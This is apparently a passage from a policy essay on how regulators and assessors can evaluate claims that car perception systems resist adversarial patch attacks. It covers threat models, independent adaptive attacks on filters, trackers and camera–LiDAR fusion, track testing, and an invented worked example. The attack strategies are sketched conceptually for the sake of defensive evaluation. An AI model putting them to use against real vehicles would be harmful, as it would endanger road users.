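Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) has worked on this gap with ZF, a car-parts maker, and TÜV Informationstechnik, a testing company. BSI's *AIMobilityAuditPrep* (2022) responded to a lack of suitable standards, methods and requirements for AI-specific risks in cars. According to B2B Cyber Security, the project took a year, produced 50 technical requirements and an expandable test environment, and tried out the tests on selected cases in simulation. A follow-up project, AIMobilityAudit, was to develop concrete test criteria. BSI limited the first project to certain aspects of automotive AI, so the requirements are only a starting point for an audit.

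When the project launched, Hammerschmidt reported in *R&D project develops security guidelines for AI applications in cars* that its longer-term aim was a technical guideline made of separate modules. That format makes sense for requirements that change slowly, such as keeping records, but it would work less well for a fixed list of attacks, which developers could learn to pass.

The closest precedent for organised adaptive testing is Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), a programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. GARD funded theory, defences and ways of evaluating them. DARPA (2021) released public tools from the programme, including Armory, a software testbed for running new attacks on defences, and *APRICOT*, a stored suite of patch photographs.

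In one written threat model for Armory, evaluators were to attack each defence with black-box, white-box and adaptive attacks. The black-box attack would use a held-back model or dataset as a substitute for the real one. Evaluators were to judge for themselves the largest change an attacker could make, as long as a person wouldn't notice it at a quick glance. This may be acceptable in research, but two evaluators could get very different results, so a threat model for product approval needs a numerical limit on the change.

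GARD also produced simple defences that each represent a common idea, which DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, calls "test dummies". They were meant for training, but an assessor could also use them to check an attack team. If the team can't break the dummies, the assessor shouldn't put much weight on its failure to break a product.

GARD was a research programme and did not certify anything. Its original version of Armory is now only for GARD participants, but other users can install a successor, Armory-library. An assessor could start from Armory-library to run such tests on a car's perception software, but would have to add the tracker, the other sensors and the rest of the vehicle.

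### What to settle before the attack

The assessor should start with a written threat model. For a stop-sign detector, it might describe an attacker who has the design and weights, can spend three months preparing, and may put one printed patch covering up to a tenth of the sign's area on any stop sign. The attacker's goal is to make a car approaching at 25 to 35 mph in daylight fail to stop. Without the area limit, a supplier could dismiss any successful patch as too large, and without a stated goal, it could report whichever measure looks best, such as the lower of the two false-detection rates on *APRICOT*.

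Next, the supplier should hand over the complete defended system, including its filters, thresholds, tracker, cross-checks and camera settings, and stop changing it. The EU's automated-driving rules already require manufacturers to identify the software relevant to an approval, and the attack report should use the same version number. Even a small change can make an attack irrelevant. When Zhang, Chang and colleagues replaced the detector behind their blurring defence, the strongest of their three attacks became the weakest. If a supplier did the same between the attack and the sale, a low ASR would describe a different system from the one sold.

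The attackers should not be the people who designed the defence. SAC's developers found that it withstood strong adaptive attacks, but two other teams later got past it. Designers can miss weaknesses without being dishonest, because they know why their defence ought to work and may test only for the weaknesses they have already thought of. The independent team needs the design documents, source code and weights, or it will spend much of its time reconstructing them. The report should also state the team's budget in working days, computing time, queries to the system and hours on a test track.

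Attackers with a set budget can still use too little of what the threat model allows. In the original tests of CARLO, for example, the attacker only rotated and shifted a ready-made pattern of points. The assessor should therefore compare the attacks with the threat model and ask the team to justify any extra limits it put on the attacker.

### What the attackers should try

At a minimum, the team should run several published attacks unchanged on the complete system, along with patches from public suites and patches transferred from other detectors. SAC failed against four stop-sign attacks that were not adapted to it, so even these simple tests can end an evaluation early. They can also reveal a weakness that a tailored attack misses, as with the LID detector, where attacking the model without regard to the defence worked better than targeting the defence.

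After that, each part of the defence needs at least one attack designed for it. For a car with a patch filter, a tracker and a camera–LiDAR cross-check, one attack would try to avoid the filter, another to prevent the tracker from starting a track, and a third to make the sensors agree on something false. A final attack must target all the parts together. This matters because camera–LiDAR fusion usually stopped attacks that ignored the camera, but not the frustum attack, which made the two sensors agree.

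The team should also look for attacks that exploit the defence itself. The CARLO defence made it possible to hide a real car by placing false points behind it. An attacker might cause a patch filter that paints over suspicious regions to paint over the sign itself. These attacks may not work at all against the undefended system, so the team won't find them by adapting old patches.

Some newer systems use a single AI model for everything from camera images to the driving decision. In a paper for the October 2026 UN talks, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, Japan raised the difficulty of seeing how such systems make decisions. An assessor can't ask for an attack on the tracker in a system that doesn't have one. The team can still attack whatever surrounds the model, such as a speed limiter, an emergency brake or a rule that compares the steering with the route.

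### What the results have to show

A team that reports a low ASR should show that its attack works. It should first show that the attack succeeds on the undefended system, and that the system detects an unpatched sign in the same scenes. Otherwise the ASR may include signs that the detector would have missed anyway, as it did for YOLOv2 beyond 20 metres. The team should also plant weaknesses in the defended system and show that the attack finds them. The binarization test exposed a bug in one published attack this way.

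The report should give the result of the best attack the threat model allows for each scene. If the attacker may use only one patch design, it should instead give the overall result of the best single patch.

The strongest patches then have to be tested on a real sign in front of the real car. AdROD did much worse on recordings from another vehicle's camera than in its developers' own outdoor test. The driving result can also be better or worse than the detector result, as the SysAdv simulations showed. The test should cover several speeds, distances and light conditions, with enough approaches to estimate the failure rate.

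The team should also record each failed attempt, keeping the code, settings, random seeds and loss curves, and noting what it expected to happen. Without the code, Tramèr and colleagues couldn't confirm the fault they suspected in the attack on the speech-recognition defence. A full record also makes it harder to report three failed attacks and leave out a fourth that worked. Regulation 155 already requires manufacturers to keep material they open for inspection until at least ten years after production of the vehicle type ends.

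Finally, the evidence should lapse when the model, sensor or defence changes. Under Regulation 155, the manufacturer must notify the authority of any change that affects the vehicle's technical performance on cybersecurity, and the authority may order further tests. A perception model can change several times a year, so repeating the full evaluation each time would be excessive. A reasonable rule would be to rerun all stored attacks after every change, give the attackers a few days to adapt their best patches, and repeat the full evaluation when the defence or sensor changes.

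A new attack can also invalidate old evidence even when the car hasn't changed. Regulation 155 requires manufacturers to keep checking whether their measures work against new threats and to report the results at least once a year. An assessor reviewing that report could ask whether anyone has tested the car against the attacks published since the last evaluation.

### A worked claim

Suppose a supplier reports that its stop-sign detector achieves "97% detection under patch attack" (all figures in this example are invented). The supplier pasted each of the 40 patches in its test suite into 50 photographs, and the detector found the sign in 1,940 of the 2,000 resulting images.

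The supplier may say that this version detected the sign in 97% of those photographs, but not that the system is 97% robust to patches or that an attacker has a 3% chance of success. An attacker who downloaded the suite would print the most effective patch rather than pick one at random. If 9 of the 60 missed signs came from the same patch, that patch hid the sign in 9 of its 50 photographs, or 18%.

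The undefended detector's score matters too. If it was 92%, the defence added 5 points to reach the supplier's 97%.

The table shows how the wording could change as the supplier provides more evidence.

| New evidence | Invented result | Wording the assessor can accept |
|---|---|---|
| Suite score | 97% detection | "Version 4.2 detected the sign in 97% of 2,000 stored photographs." |
| Results for each patch | Strongest stored patch hides the sign in 18% of its photographs | "The strongest stored patch hid the sign in 18% of its photographs." |
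| Threat model and frozen system | No new measurement | "The claim covers one printed patch of up to a tenth of the sign. Nobody has yet attacked version 4.2 directly." |
| Standard attacks | 24% ASR | "Published attacks, run unchanged, hid the sign in up to 24% of scenes." |
| Independent attacks on every component | 41% ASR | "A team with full design access and 40 working days hid the sign in 41% of scenes." |
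| Controls | Attack succeeds in 98% of scenes without the defence and finds 47 of 50 planted weaknesses | "The attack worked on the undefended system and found 47 of 50 planted weaknesses." |
| Best patch for each scene | 52% ASR | "The team found a patch that hid the sign in 52% of scenes." |
| Track test | Car fails to stop in 3 of 20 approaches with the strongest patch | "With the strongest patch, the car failed to stop in 3 of 20 approaches at 30 mph." |

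The 41% result is enough to reject any claim that the system reliably detects patched signs, regardless of how the controls turn out. The controls help the assessor judge whether 41% is close to the most this kind of attack could achieve. If the team had found only 6 of the 50 planted weaknesses, the assessor would have to assume that a better attack could do much more damage.

The track result of 3 failures in 20 approaches is a rate of 15%, but with so few approaches the 95% interval runs from about 3% to 38%. Averaging this result with those of weaker patches would be misleading. If the team had also tested two other patches for 20 approaches each without a failure, the average over all three would be 5%, but an attacker would still use the patch that worked.

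The assessor can use the log of failed attempts to state in the claim how many attacks the team tried and where the record is kept. The claim should also state what it covers, such as "This applies to version 4.2 with the current camera." If the supplier then changes the camera, the accepted claim for the new car can cover only what the supplier has tested with the new camera.

If every attack had failed, the strongest claim the supplier would be permitted to make would be something like "A team with full design access found no successful patch in 40 working days, using an attack that found 47 of 50 planted weaknesses." This is useful evidence, and a buyer could reasonably prefer a product with this result. The supplier still couldn't write "robust to patches" without naming the limits of the search. Only a certificate could support a claim about every patch within the threat model, and only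 for the inputs and the kind of error it covers.

### Objections

Adaptive testing is expensive mainly because it takes expert time, but not every product version or minor function needs that time. An AI agent can make a first attempt for a few dollars, and stored patches cost almost nothing to run. Under Regulation 155, authorities are to focus their own tests on high risks. A supplier could likewise give the largest budget to functions where a missed object could kill someone.

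Suppliers could also share the cost by having a driving system evaluated once for several vehicle models. The UK and its Vehicle Certification Agency discussed this idea in October 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs. They noted that approving the system separately could avoid repeated assessments, and suggested keeping validation in the vehicle. In-vehicle validation is essential for defences against patches, because they can perform much worse with a different camera.

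Secrecy is a more serious concern. Weights and source code are valuable, and a leak would help real attackers. The UK paper also mentions the risk that companies withhold information from one another. But Regulation 155 already provides for confidential access to trade secrets, and an authority must refuse approval if it doesn't receive enough information to assess the vehicle. Testers can run their attacks on the supplier's premises so that the weights stay there. The public report can describe the threat model, budget and results without including a working adversarial patch.

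GARD's manager, Bruce Draper, said in an announcement reported by MeriTalk that the programme was "taking a page from cryptography" and encouraging an open exchange of ideas and tools. Cryptographers assume that opponents will learn how a system works. Some suppliers may reject that assumption, argue that secrecy is part of the defence, and claim only black-box robustness. Their claim then has to include the condition, as in "robust as long as nobody obtains the weights". Suppliers leave this condition out, probably because it makes the claim less attractive to buyers.

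Adaptive testing also has no natural end, since an attacker can always try one more idea. This is true of any search for weaknesses, including ordinary software security testing. The practical answer is to agree on a budget beforehand, based on the resources of the attacker in the threat model. The team should continue past that budget if a recent idea has sharply raised the ASR, because the search is still productive.

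Two independent teams can give a rough idea of how much remains. Suppose one finds 6 distinct weaknesses and the other finds 5, with 3 in common. If the teams searched independently and every weakness was equally easy to find, the estimated total would be

$$\hat{N} = \frac{6 \times 5}{3} = 10$$

The teams have found 8 weaknesses between them, so about 2 remain. Ecologists use the same calculation to count animals, and software inspectors have used it to estimate remaining defects. For attacks, the estimate will usually be too low, because both teams will find the easy weaknesses and miss the hard ones. If the teams found no weaknesses in common, that would be more worrying than any particular estimate, because it would suggest that many remain unfound.

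Poor repeatability troubles regulators because they have to treat manufacturers equally, and one supplier may face a brilliant team while another faces a mediocre one. The problem lies in failed attacks, which depend on who was trying. When an attack succeeds, the team stores the patch, the scene and the software version, and anyone with access can run it again. The assessor can reduce the problem by using the same budget for every supplier, requiring teams to break a set of test dummies first, and having a second team review the record when the first finds no successful attack.

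These steps won't make adaptive results suitable for ranking products. A system with an attack success rate of 41% under a strong attack may be safer than one with 10% under a weak attack. If a buyer needs a ranking, it is better to run the same standard attacks on every product, then use adaptive attacks to test the claims made for the leading ones.

### What to keep fixed suites for

Corruption suites remain the right tool for common sensor problems. The EU's automated-driving rules require a vehicle to recognise rain, snow and fog as limits on where and when it can operate. Adding simulated fog to stored sensor data can help a manufacturer find the fog density at which its detector begins to fail, but the manufacturer still needs recordings of real fog to confirm the result.

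In attack testing, fixed patches are best used as a quick screen before expert work begins and as a regression test afterwards. The most useful suite may be one that the supplier builds from every patch that has worked against its products. If an old patch works again after a software update, the update has reopened a known vulnerability.

The supplier shouldn't train on all of that collection, because a later pass may then show only that the model has learned those patches. It could set aside a third of the patches for the assessor to hold, including every patch from some attack methods and not just individual images.
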